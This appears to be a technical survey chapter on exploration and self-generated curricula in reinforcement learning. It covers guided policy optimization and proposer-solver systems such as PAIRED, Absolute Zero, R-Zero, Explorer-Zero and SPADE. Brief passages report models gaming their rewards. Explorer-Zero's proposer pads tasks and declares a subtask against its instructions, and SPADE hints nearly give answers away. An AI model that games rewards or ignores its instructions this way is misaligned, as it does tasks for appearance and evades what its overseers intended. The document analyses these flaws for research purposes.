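The same exploration problem arises when language models learn to solve mathematics problems from rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that a model with four billion weights failed all 32 attempts at more than half the problems in a common training set.

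To address this, the researchers put the beginning of a correct solution, often written by a person, into the prompt and tell the model to build on it. The model trains on both the guided problems and the original ones. What it learns with guidance carries over to the unguided problems. The researchers think this is partly because the model often goes back and reconsiders the steps it was given, so its guided attempts cover some of the same states as its unguided ones.

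With this method, the model solved 10% more of the hard training problems than with standard reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. On competition problems, up to 58% of its single attempts were correct, compared with 48% before training. Adding easier problems to the training set did not help, because the model mostly improved on those instead of the hard ones.

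Imitating complete solutions worked less well, for reasons similar to those in the robot experiments. A solution can lead the model to a useful state even if the model shouldn't learn to write that solution itself. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports that supervised training on another policy's solutions made the model's later attempts less varied, which may hurt exploration. However, the beginnings of solutions from a different family of models worked as well for guidance as the beginnings of the model's own solutions.

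### Guides that know more than the learner

A guide can be very good at a task and still be a bad example for the learner. In a simulator, for instance, it may have access to exact speeds and positions that the learner's sensors do not measure. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) illustrates the problem with two small games.

In the first game, opening the correct one of two doors earns 1 and opening the other earns 0. The guide knows which door is correct. The learner does not, but it can find out by listening, which reduces its reward by 0.1. The guide never listens because it already knows the answer. A learner that copies it sees only that the guide opens each door half the time, so it learns to pick at random and earns 0.5 on average, whereas listening first would earn 0.9. A jump start would not help either, because the guide never brings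 the learner to a state where it has listened.

The second game has no option to listen, and the left door earns 2 when it is correct while the right door still earns 1. A learner that copies the guide again chooses at random, which earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door would earn 1. In general, a learner that imitates a better-informed guide learns the average of the guide's actions over all the situations that look the same to the learner, and this average can be a bad policy even if each action is good in its own situation.

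Guided Policy Optimization (GPO) trains the guide and the learner together, so that the guide never gets far ahead.

1. The guide acts in the environment and collects experience.
2. The guide improves its policy with reinforcement learning, using all the information it has.
3. The learner imitates the improved guide, using only its own observations.
4. The guide goes back to the learner's policy, and the cycle starts again.

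In the second game, suppose the guide and the learner both start by opening the left door 50% of the time. When the left door is correct, the reward of 2 might lead the guide to raise this to 60%. When the right door is correct, the reward of 1 leads to a change half as large, down to 45%. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, so it imitates the average, 52.5%. The guide then restarts from 52.5% in both cases. Over many cycles, the learner learns to open the left door every time. Without step 4, the guide would reach 100% in one case and 0% in the other, and the average would be 50%.

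Li and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions the learner's updates match those of a standard reinforcement learning method applied directly to the learner. The benefit is that the guide does the difficult trial-and-error learning with full information, while the learner only has to imitate it. In practice, they let the guide stay slightly ahead, within a set distance of the learner's policy, rather than resetting it completely, and they usually also train the learner on rewards.

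The researchers tested GPO on simulated robots whose learners received noisy observations that left out speeds. The better of GPO's two main versions generally did best, ahead of a standard method called PPO and a variant in which only the critic had full information. Methods that used a fully trained guide did well on only two of the robots, and their performance fell quickly as the noise increased.

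GPO also did better than PPO on most of 15 tasks that require memory, such as card games. It did worse on the hardest version of a counting task, where the learner could not follow the guide because its memory could not hold all the counts. Allowing a larger distance between the guide and learner policies helped on easy tasks and hurt on harder ones.

### When an intervention is worth it

If the guide must intervene sparingly, it matters where it does so. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (He and Li, 2026) measured the value of replacing a single step in a learner's solution. The learner was a language model with 1.7 billion weights, and the guide was one with four billion. Papers on language models usually call them the student and the teacher.

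The researchers took 30,000 steps from the learner's attempts at 1,200 mathematics problems. From the point just before each step, they had the learner finish the solution 128 times in each of three ways: on its own, after repeating its original step, and after a step written by the guide. The value of a step is the learner's success rate after that step minus its success rate on its own. The table gives averages in percentage points.

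| Original attempt | Learner's own step | Guide's step |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | +3.2 | +0.7 |
| Failed | −2.1 | +6.4 |

The pattern in the learner's column is almost inevitable, because the value of the learner's own step, averaged over everything it might do next, is zero by definition, and successful attempts contain more of the better steps. The guide's column is more informative. The guide's interventions were about nine times as valuable in failed attempts as in successful ones, probably because in successful attempts the learner was often already likely to reach the right answer.

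Even in failed attempts, the guide's step lowered the measured success rate in 26% of cases and raised it in 50%. Some of these changes are noise, since the typical random error in a single comparison can be about 6 points. The benefit also depends on the guide, as a weaker one with the same number of weights added only 2.2 points in failed attempts and 1.5 in successful ones.

Interventions in failed attempts helped most on problems of intermediate difficulty. To see why, suppose a solution has five steps, the learner has the same probability of getting each one right, and the guide replaces one step with a correct one.

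| Learner's success per step | Success without help | Success with one correct step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| 80% | 33% | 41% | 8 points |
| 99% | 95% | 96% | 1 point |

On an easy problem there is little left to gain, and on a hard one the learner will probably make another mistake. He and Li point out that a low value on the hardest problems therefore does not mean guidance is useless there. One step may not be enough, and the results of Qu and colleagues suggest that a longer start can help.

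He and Li then used these findings to train the learner. When an attempt succeeds, it learns from the reward. When an attempt fails, it learns from the guide, through a method called *on-policy distillation*. The guide does not write anything in this method. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) in the learner's attempt a score:

log(guide's probability for the token) − log(learner's probability for the token)

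If the guide gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the learner gives it 0.3, the score is about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. The method also makes larger updates on problems the learner rarely solves.

Before training, the learner averaged 43.8% on eight tests of mathematics, science and logic. The best method that used only rewards raised this to 52.9%, the best that used only the guide raised it to 55.8%, and combining rewards with the guide raised it to 59.4%. A larger learner, with four billion weights, reached 73.1%, slightly above its guide's 72.5%. In successful attempts, steps to which the guide assigned a higher probability were, if anything, slightly less valuable to the learner, which is one reason to rely less on the guide in those attempts.

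### Training the guide to continue the learner's work

A guide that scores or continues a learner's solution has to work with what the learner has written, including its mistakes. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a guide can do this by having it solve problems from scratch, then continue a smaller learner's partial solutions, cut off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length.

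They compared three versions of the guide: one with no further training, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on complete problems, and one, which they call the prepared guide, trained on the learner's partial solutions. The prepared guide could not change what the learner had written, and it received a reward if its continuation led to the right answer. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

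| Guide | From scratch | Continuing the learner's work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.8% | 53.7% | 4.1 points |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.6% | 54.2% | 7.5 points |
| Prepared on partial solutions | 60.2% | 56.7% | 3.5 points |

Ordinary training improved the guide by 3.8 points at solving problems, but by only 0.5 points at continuing the learner's work. The prepared guide was slightly worse than the ordinarily trained one at solving problems from scratch, but clearly better at continuing the learner's work, especially when the learner had already written more than half of the solution.

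Ma and colleagues then used each guide to train a learner with 1.7 billion weights, whose accuracy was 22.5% before training. In one version, the guide only scored the learner's tokens. In the other, it could also take over up to twice per attempt, for at most 256 tokens each time. It did so when its most likely next token was a word such as "Wait" or "However" and no such word was among the learner's five most likely tokens. This reverses the order of a jump start, because the learner begins and the guide takes over later.

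| Guide | Learner's accuracy, scores only | Learner's accuracy, scores and takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 39.4% | 45.4% |
| Prepared on partial solutions | 41.3% | 47.7% |

Making the guide better at solving problems did not make it a better guide. Preparing it on partial solutions raised the learner's score by about two points, and allowing takeovers raised the score by five to six. With takeovers allowed, the prepared guide had a similar advantage over the ordinarily trained one when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

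Preparation rewarded correct answers rather than the learner's improvement, which some exploration policies train on directly. The prepared guide also helped a smaller learner, with 0.6 billion weights, whose partial solutions it had never seen. With this learner, the gain over the ordinarily trained guide was only about one point, which may be partly due to chance.

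## Networks that set tasks for another network

Qu and colleagues trained a language model that failed all 32 attempts at more than half of its training problems, so it could learn nothing from those problems. A partial solution from a guide makes such a problem easier. Researchers can also replace the problem by training a second network, the *proposer*, to set tasks that suit the current ability of the learner, or *solver*. The *solve rate* is the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed.

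### Learning from differences between attempts

Most of the language models in this section train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a method from 2024. The solver makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives a reward R. GRPO converts the reward into an *advantage*:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

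| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, there is no difference to learn from. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that a group of G attempts is wasted in this way is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

A group of attempts is wasted if all of them succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, the chance of this is less than 1% if the solver's success rate p is 1/2, but 34% if p is 1/8 or 7/8. More attempts help, but hard tasks need many, which takes a lot of computation. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Explorer-Zero* that if the solver succeeds once in a hundred tries, 85% of groups of 16 and 53% of groups of 64 are wasted. Getting below 5% takes 299 attempts per task.

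A fixed set of problems also stops being useful for training, because the solver eventually succeeds at all the problems it can learn. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this without a proposer network. It uses programs that generate puzzles from a few settings, such as how many numbers an arithmetic puzzle contains, and searches for settings at which the solver succeeds only sometimes. On one of the paper's five tasks, the solver scored 71.8, against 33.3 with the alternatives tested. Someone must first write the puzzle generator, whereas a proposer network can set tasks that nobody has programmed.

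The solve rate is only a rough guide to how much a network can learn from a task. Guessing a coin flip has a solve rate of 1/2, but there is nothing to learn from it. A proposer rewarded for medium difficulty can therefore keep setting random tasks, just as the curious agent kept watching a random screen.

### Alice and Bob

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two networks, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In one version of the game, Bob then has to return the environment to its initial state. In the other, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped.

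If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = c × max(0, t_B − t_A)

R_B = −c × t_B

where c scales the rewards to the size of those in the task that Bob will eventually have to do. An episode has a limit of t_max steps. If Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as t_max − t_A. The table uses the values from one of the experiments, a limit of 80 steps and c = 0.1.

| Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
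|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | fails (70) | 6 | −7 |
| 30 | fails (50) | 2 | −5 |
| 40 | fails (40) | 0 | −4 |

Alice gets the highest reward for a short task that Bob cannot finish, so Alice's best strategy is to find the simplest tasks that Bob cannot do. Rewarding a proposer for the solver's failures would normally encourage impossible tasks, but Alice has to carry out each task before setting it. In the repeat version, this proves that the task is possible, as long as nothing in the environment is random. In the undo version, the proof also requires that Bob can reverse Alice's actions.

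For small environments without randomness, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that Bob eventually takes the shortest route between any two states. If Bob were slow on some route, Alice could earn a reward by taking it quickly and leaving Bob to repeat it, and Bob would then have a reason to improve. The argument assumes that episodes can start in any state and that Alice and Bob keep improving until neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, a point that networks may not reach.

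In most of the experiments, Bob trained on a mixture of this game and a target task with its own rewards.

- **A corridor of 25 cells.** Bob had to walk to a given cell and stop there. The game itself requires essentially the same thing, so here Bob trained on the game alone. The game worked about as well as a bonus for visiting rarely seen cells. An Alice that moved at random helped at first but later held Bob back, because it never set a long journey.
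- **A maze with a light switch, a locked door and a key switch.** Bob learned to reach a flag much faster with the game than without it. Alice's tasks at first involved no objects, then one, two and three. A random Alice never used more than one.
- **A car that has to rock its way out of a valley.** Training on the target task alone failed. The game did about as well as two established exploration methods.
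- **A swimming worm that collects apples.** Bob earned rewards sooner than with the same two exploration methods, but ended at about the same level as one of them.
- **Building soldiers in StarCraft.** Bob learned faster than without the game and ended with a higher score than with a bonus for rarely seen states.

These comparisons, except the one in the corridor, include only the time spent on the target task. In one version of the worm experiment, the game took up three quarters of all steps, so the agent used four times as much experience as the comparison includes.

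The maze also shows how the game can teach Bob the wrong habit. In the target task, the light always starts off and Bob has to turn it on. When Bob has to undo Alice's actions in the game and the light usually starts on, Alice turns it off and Bob practices turning it on. If the light usually starts off, Bob practices leaving it off, which makes the target task especially hard. The effects are reversed when Bob has to repeat Alice's actions instead. With the light off at the start of 30% of games, undoing worked well and repeating worked poorly, because only undoing taught Bob a habit he needed for the target task, even though both versions adjust the difficulty in the same way.

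### A network that generates goals

Alice can only set tasks by acting them out. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead trained a network to output the goal directly, for example as a position that a robot should reach. They wanted goals of intermediate difficulty, which *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarizes as

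P_min < probability that the solver reaches the goal < P_max

Suppose the limits are 10% and 90%, and a robot reaches points one meter away 95% of the time, reaches points three meters away 40% of the time, and never reaches points six meters away. Only the points at three meters qualify. Once the robot reaches them reliably, the qualifying goals will be farther away.

The proposer is a modified generative adversarial network.

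1. The solver practices on a batch of goals, and each goal receives the label 1 if its success rate lies between the limits and 0 if not.
2. A *discriminator* network trains to predict these labels.
3. A *generator* network, which turns random numbers into goals, trains to produce goals to which the discriminator gives a high score.
4. The generator produces the next batch.

Unlike an ordinary adversarial network, which learns only from examples of what it should produce, this one also learns from goals that were too easy or too hard. A goal inside a wall has a success rate of zero, so it becomes an example of what to avoid. The generator can still propose such goals until the discriminator has learned about them. Alice cannot, because she must reach a state before setting it as a task.

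The same researchers criticized the game between Alice and Bob as inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that the analysis assumed a sudden jump in Bob's ability relative to Alice's, which they thought unlikely in practice.

### PAIRED

A proposer that designs whole environments, such as mazes, has more ways to go wrong, because nothing guarantees that a maze has a way through. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, solved this with a second solver. Their method is called PAIRED. The learner is the *protagonist*, the second solver is the *antagonist*, and the proposer's reward is

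antagonist's return − protagonist's return

This gap estimates *regret*, the difference between what the protagonist achieved and what the best policy would have. The table uses invented returns to compare it with a simpler rule, *minimax* training, which rewards the proposer for making the protagonist's return as low as possible.

| Maze | Protagonist | Antagonist | Minimax reward | PAIRED reward |
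|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Winding path | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under minimax training, the proposer gets the highest reward for a maze whose goal is walled off. Under PAIRED, it gets no more reward for that maze than for an open floor, and the most for a maze with a winding path to the goal. As the protagonist masters simple mazes, the proposer has to design more complex ones to maintain a gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's.

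Dennis and colleagues treat the proposer and the antagonist as one team and the protagonist as the other. They show that if neither team can do better by changing only its own strategy, the proposer generates the environments with the highest regret. In their experiments, protagonists trained with PAIRED learned more complex behavior than those trained on random environments or with minimax methods. The PAIRED protagonists also did better in difficult new environments without further training.

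The estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If a maze is solvable but neither solver has found the way, the gap is zero, although the protagonist could learn a lot from it. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) improved PAIRED, partly by rewarding the proposer and both solvers for keeping their choices varied. On mazes, car racing and a two-legged walker, the improved version roughly caught up with methods that store useful environments and return to them, but did not clearly outperform them.

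### Absolute Zero

In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Absolute Zero*, a single language model plays both roles. It writes small programming tasks and then tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks the results. Each task contains a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might add up the digits of a number, so that the input 385 gives the output 16. The model practices three kinds of task:

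- **Deduction.** Given the program and the input 385, predict the output.
- **Abduction.** Given the program and the output 16, find an input that produces it. An answer of 79 counts as correct, because the interpreter runs the program on it and also gets 16.
- **Induction.** Given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. The interpreter tests it on further inputs that the model has not seen.

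The proposer writes only the program and the input, and the interpreter computes the output, so the model cannot attach a wrong answer to a task. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. This last check excludes most tasks whose answers are random. Training can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer's prompt includes examples of earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

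If s is the solver's measured solve rate, the proposer's reward is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

Zhao and colleagues trained several existing models this way. The average score of a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 specialized in programming rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on programming and mathematics tests. It gained 5.0 points in programming and 15.2 in mathematics, even though it practiced only on programs. Bigger models gained more, with average gains of 5.7 points at three billion weights and 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model with eight billion weights gained 3.2.

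Absolute Zero's score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of this size trained on human-written problems. However, the earlier model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, while Absolute Zero started from the programming version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored 46.8, which was 1.8 points below the 48.6 that the earlier model reached with 57,000 human-written problems.

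Zhao and colleagues got most of the benefit without training the proposer. When they trained only the solver and used prompts to propose tasks, the average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both. Removing the examples of earlier tasks from the prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8. Leaving out induction tasks also gave 43.8, and training on deduction tasks alone gave 43.3.

### R-Zero

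A code interpreter can't check the answers to most questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a language model. One copy, the proposer, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the solver, answers each question several times. The solver's most common answer is treated as correct.

1. The proposer writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The proposer trains on a reward for questions that divide the solver's answers, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
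2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 new questions. The system keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree with the most common one.
3. The solver trains on these questions, with a reward of 1 for giving the most common answer and 0 for any other.
4. The cycle starts again with the improved solver.

If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward before the penalty is

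1 − 2|p − 1/2|

This reward depends on how often the solver's answers agree, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the solver gets a question right once in eight attempts. If it gives the same wrong answer the other seven times, p is 7/8 and the proposer receives 0.25. If four of the wrong answers agree and the other three are all different, p is 1/2 and the proposer receives the full reward of 1. In both cases, the solver would train towards a wrong answer if the question passed the filter. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer samples of the questions that passed, its answers matched 79% of the labels in the first round and 63% in the third.

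The solvers improved anyway. After three rounds, the average score of a Qwen3 model with four billion weights rose from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics tests and from 26.3 to 31.2 on three tests of general reasoning. The paper's abstract gives gains of 6.5 and 7.5 points, which do not match these averages. The eight-billion-weight version rose from 48.6 to 53.7 in mathematics. OctoThinker models, which are Llama models with additional training, gained 2.7 points with three billion weights and 2.1 with eight billion. Further rounds made the solvers worse.

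Training the four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with human labels gave an average score of 50.6, less than a point above R-Zero. Training with R-Zero first and then with the human labels gave the best results, 2.35 points higher than the human labels alone.

Training the proposer made a larger difference here than in Absolute Zero. With questions from an untrained proposer, the four-billion-parameter model reached only 45.0, so the trained proposer added 4.9 points. With the eight-billion-parameter model, it added 1.6. Keeping the two networks separate also helped. When one network played both roles, the best average was 47.3 instead of 49.1, and fewer of the majority answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it has written. Absolute Zero can use a single network with less risk because the interpreter checks answers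 independently of the model.

### How the rewards compare

The table evaluates both formulas at three solve rates. For R-Zero, "solve rate" means agreement with the most common answer.

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the most to the hardest tasks that the solver ever solves. In practice the preference is weaker, because a very hard task usually produces no success at all and earns nothing. If a task's true solve rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the average reward is

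(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts per task, the average reward is highest at a solve rate of about 26%. It is 0.53 at a solve rate of 1/8, barely more than the 0.50 at 1/2, and only 0.07 at 1/100.

There is a case for preferring a task with a success rate of 1/8 to one with a rate of 7/8. A group of eight attempts is equally likely to be wasted on either, but the solver has little left to gain on the easier task. Faro and colleagues choose their puzzle settings with the same formula as Absolute Zero and call it regret, as in PAIRED. A single success shows that the task is possible, so the formula compares the solver with one that always succeeds. This removes the need for a second solver but can overestimate regret. If the solver guesses a multiple-choice answer correctly once in four attempts, the formula gives a reward of 0.75, even if the solver has no way of working out the answer.

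*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the two systems on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No further training | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 41.8% | 46.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion weights | 24.7% | 35.5% | 34.9% |

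The figures for Absolute Zero come from another paper, so one-point differences mean little. It is still surprising that R-Zero did as well with unchecked labels as Absolute Zero did with checked ones. One reason may be that R-Zero trains on mathematics, which makes up five of the nine tests, while Absolute Zero trains only on programming.

The size of the gains also depends on how one tests the original model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the four-billion-parameter model scored 87.8% before R-Zero training in Huang and colleagues' tests and 72.4% in Wei and colleagues'. After training, it scored 92.1% and 90.1%, respectively. The gain was therefore about 4 percentage points in Huang and colleagues' tests and about 18 in Wei and colleagues', although the final scores were only about 2 points apart.

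Wei and colleagues argue that difficulty alone is a poor guide to what a solver should practice, because many different questions can expose the same weakness. A proposer can also lengthen a question by adding a story without requiring anything new of the solver. In their system, another language model compares the solver's failed attempts with attempts that reached the majority answer and describes what went wrong. The proposer then writes questions about the most frequent causes of failure. When a four-billion-parameter model made these comparisons, the smaller Qwen3 solver reached 53.5% on the nine tests, 5.6 points above R-Zero. The gain comes from the system as a whole, which also uses a stricter filter.

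### Tasks that the proposer has already carried out

An agent that operates apps or moves things around a house needs tasks that are possible in its current situation. A network that proposes tasks after seeing only the starting point often can't tell which ones are possible. Checking whether the agent succeeded is also harder than checking the output of a program. It took people five months to create the tasks and tests for AppWorld, a test environment with imitations of apps such as Spotify and Venmo.

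Explorer-Zero, the system by Liu, Belli and colleagues, returns to Alice's method. The proposer acts in the environment first and describes the task afterwards.

1. It explores and announces a task it intends to set.
2. It carries out the task. Whenever it completes a meaningful part, it can declare a *subtask*, and the system saves the state of the environment.
3. It writes the final description of the task, and the system saves the final state.
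4. The environment returns to its starting state. The solver receives the description, but neither the saved states nor the proposer's actions.
5. The system compares the changes that the solver made with the changes in the saved states.

In one example from a text-based household, the proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, declared "Cool a plate" as a subtask and put the plate back. The solver then had to cool a plate and leave it in the cabinet. No person or language model had to write a test, and the proposer had shown the task was possible.

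A solver that reaches the final state receives a reward of 1. Otherwise its reward is the share of subtasks it completed. For example, if a task has three subtasks and three failed attempts complete zero, one and two of them, the rewards are 0, 0.33 and 0.67. GRPO can learn from these differences even though no attempt succeeded. By the end of training on AppWorld, about 22% of attempts received a reward of zero, compared with 39% in a version without subtasks. An attempt that completes every subtask but fails the task also receives 1, which is a flaw in the scheme.

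For a valid task with measured solve rate p, the proposer's reward is

1 − |2p − 1| + 0.3 × number of subtasks + 0.3 × number of different kinds of action

The first part is the same function as in R-Zero, but here p measures success at reaching a saved state. The other parts can outweigh it. A task with three subtasks and four kinds of action earns 2.1 even if the solver never completes it, while a task with a solve rate of 1/2, no subtasks and two kinds of action earns 1.6. This could encourage the proposer to pad its tasks. In one recorded case, it declared logging in to Spotify as a subtask, against its instructions. Overall, though, a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task than in a version without subtasks, and its explorations were not longer.

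The table shows the share of test tasks that the agents completed. The agents had four billion weights in ALFWorld, the text-based household, and ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory, and 30 billion in AppWorld. Self-Challenging is an earlier system whose proposer also acts in the environment and writes tests, but is not trained.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
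| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero, adapted to these tasks | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero reached 59.67%, compared with 62.65% for training on human-written tasks. Repeated tests of the same agents varied by about two to three points, so this difference could be partly chance. The gaps in the other two environments are too large for chance to explain. The agents in the last row trained on both kinds of task and did best, but they also trained for longer.

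Liu, Belli and colleagues also tested a proposer that wrote tasks without acting in the environment first. As in R-Zero, they treated the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct. In ScienceWorld, the resulting agent completed 4.8% of the tasks, less than the untrained model. Letting the proposer act first raised the figure to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%. In AppWorld, the three versions reached 29.5%, 45.8% and 59.7%. Subtasks helped most on AppWorld's most complex tasks and little on its simple ones.

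### Environments written as programs

Explorer-Zero sets tasks in an environment built by someone else. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes the whole environment as a Python program, including its starting state, the effect of each action, and the rewards. One language model plays both roles. Some of its environments are games and puzzles that take several moves. Others are sets of simulated tools, with a database that the tools change and three to five instructions from an imaginary user.

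For each environment the proposer also writes a hint, and the solver plays 16 times with it and at least 16 times without it. The difference is another estimate of regret:

average reward with the hint − average reward without it

The solver with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. The network that sets the tasks gets no reward for an impossible environment, where the hint doesn't help, or for one that the solver has already mastered. In one puzzle about probing an optical fiber, the solver's average reward rose from 0 without the hint to 1 with it.

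This measure has a loophole, since a hint that gives away the solution produces a large difference on almost any task. The instructions forbid the proposer to reveal the exact answer, but the hint for the fiber puzzle nearly did. Hints can also mislead the solver. With the two smaller models the researchers trained, the estimated regret was below zero for long periods. Regret makes up only 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% depends on the solve rate without the hint, and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%.

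To keep the environments varied, the proposer starts from documents in a large collection of web pages, textbooks or code, and from a record of its earlier environments. Even so, at the end of training the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the environments. The proposer did learn to make them harder. The share of its physics environments that printed the relevant formula in the opening text fell from 25% to 5%.

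After SPADE training on generated games, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights rose from 50.2 to 58.3 on an average of eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning puzzles. The same model reached 53.0 when trained on 400 environments that people had built, and 51.4 when trained on environments that it had generated once, before training. Most of SPADE's gain came from the reasoning puzzles, which resemble the generated games. The model gained only about one point on each of two sets of competition mathematics. With generated tools, it improved from 62.0 to 75.9 on one test of tool use, and by four to six points on two others.

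A fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also gave an average of 53.0. This suggests that adapting the environments to the solver helps more than having a stronger model write them. The comparison is inexact because the GPT-5.5 set was also made without a record of earlier environments. When the researchers left the proposer untrained and also removed the record, the average fell to 40.5, almost ten points below the model's score before any training. Leaving the proposer untrained had lowered Absolute Zero's score by only 1.4 points, but its tasks were short programs that an interpreter could check, whereas SPADE's proposer also has to write the rules and the rewards.

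## Why task-setting loops stall or collapse, and what keeps them stable

R-Zero's solvers began to get worse after three rounds of training. Many systems that train a proposer and a solver together have similar problems. Some collapse, ending with lower accuracy than they started with. Others stall because the proposer stops producing tasks the solver can learn from.

### A filter on the tasks

Most attempts to prevent collapse change the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of the rewards with that of a *data gate*, a filter that controls which generated tasks enter the training set. As in Absolute Zero, one language model was both proposer and solver, in this case Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion weights. The proposer wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicted the output.

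In some runs, the solver earned a reward of 1 for matching the Python interpreter's output. In others, it earned a *self-consistency reward*, the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer, right or wrong. The proposer earned more for tasks the solver failed. The researchers measured failure against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed for the program.

With the gate on, a program entered the training set only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. Otherwise, any response in the right format could enter. The researchers ran seven of the eight combinations, in Python and in a small artificial language. Before training, the model's accuracy was 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

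| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
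| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, runs always learned with the gate and always collapsed without it, whatever the rewards. In the third row, neither reward used the interpreter, yet accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67. The gate does use the interpreter, but only to check whether a program has a definite output. It doesn't pass that output to the solver.

### How agreement replaces correctness

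Suppose a program prints 42. Of the solver's 16 attempts, nine answer 40, five answer 42, and the other two each give a different number. The self-consistency reward for each attempt is the fraction of attempts that gave the same answer, so 40 earns 0.56, 42 earns 0.31, and the other two answers earn 0.06 each. The average reward is about 0.42, and GRPO makes attempts above the average more likely, so the wrong answer, 40, becomes more common and the right one becomes rarer. Once all 16 attempts answer 40, they all earn the full reward, which leaves no differences for the solver to learn from, and it keeps giving the wrong answer.

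He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated how fast this happens with a simpler reward, 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its previous version. If the most common answer has probability p, a complete update raises it to

p e^(1/β) / [p e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The formula is the same for right and wrong answers. It assumes that the most common answer never changes, and in practice a single training step produces only part of each increase.

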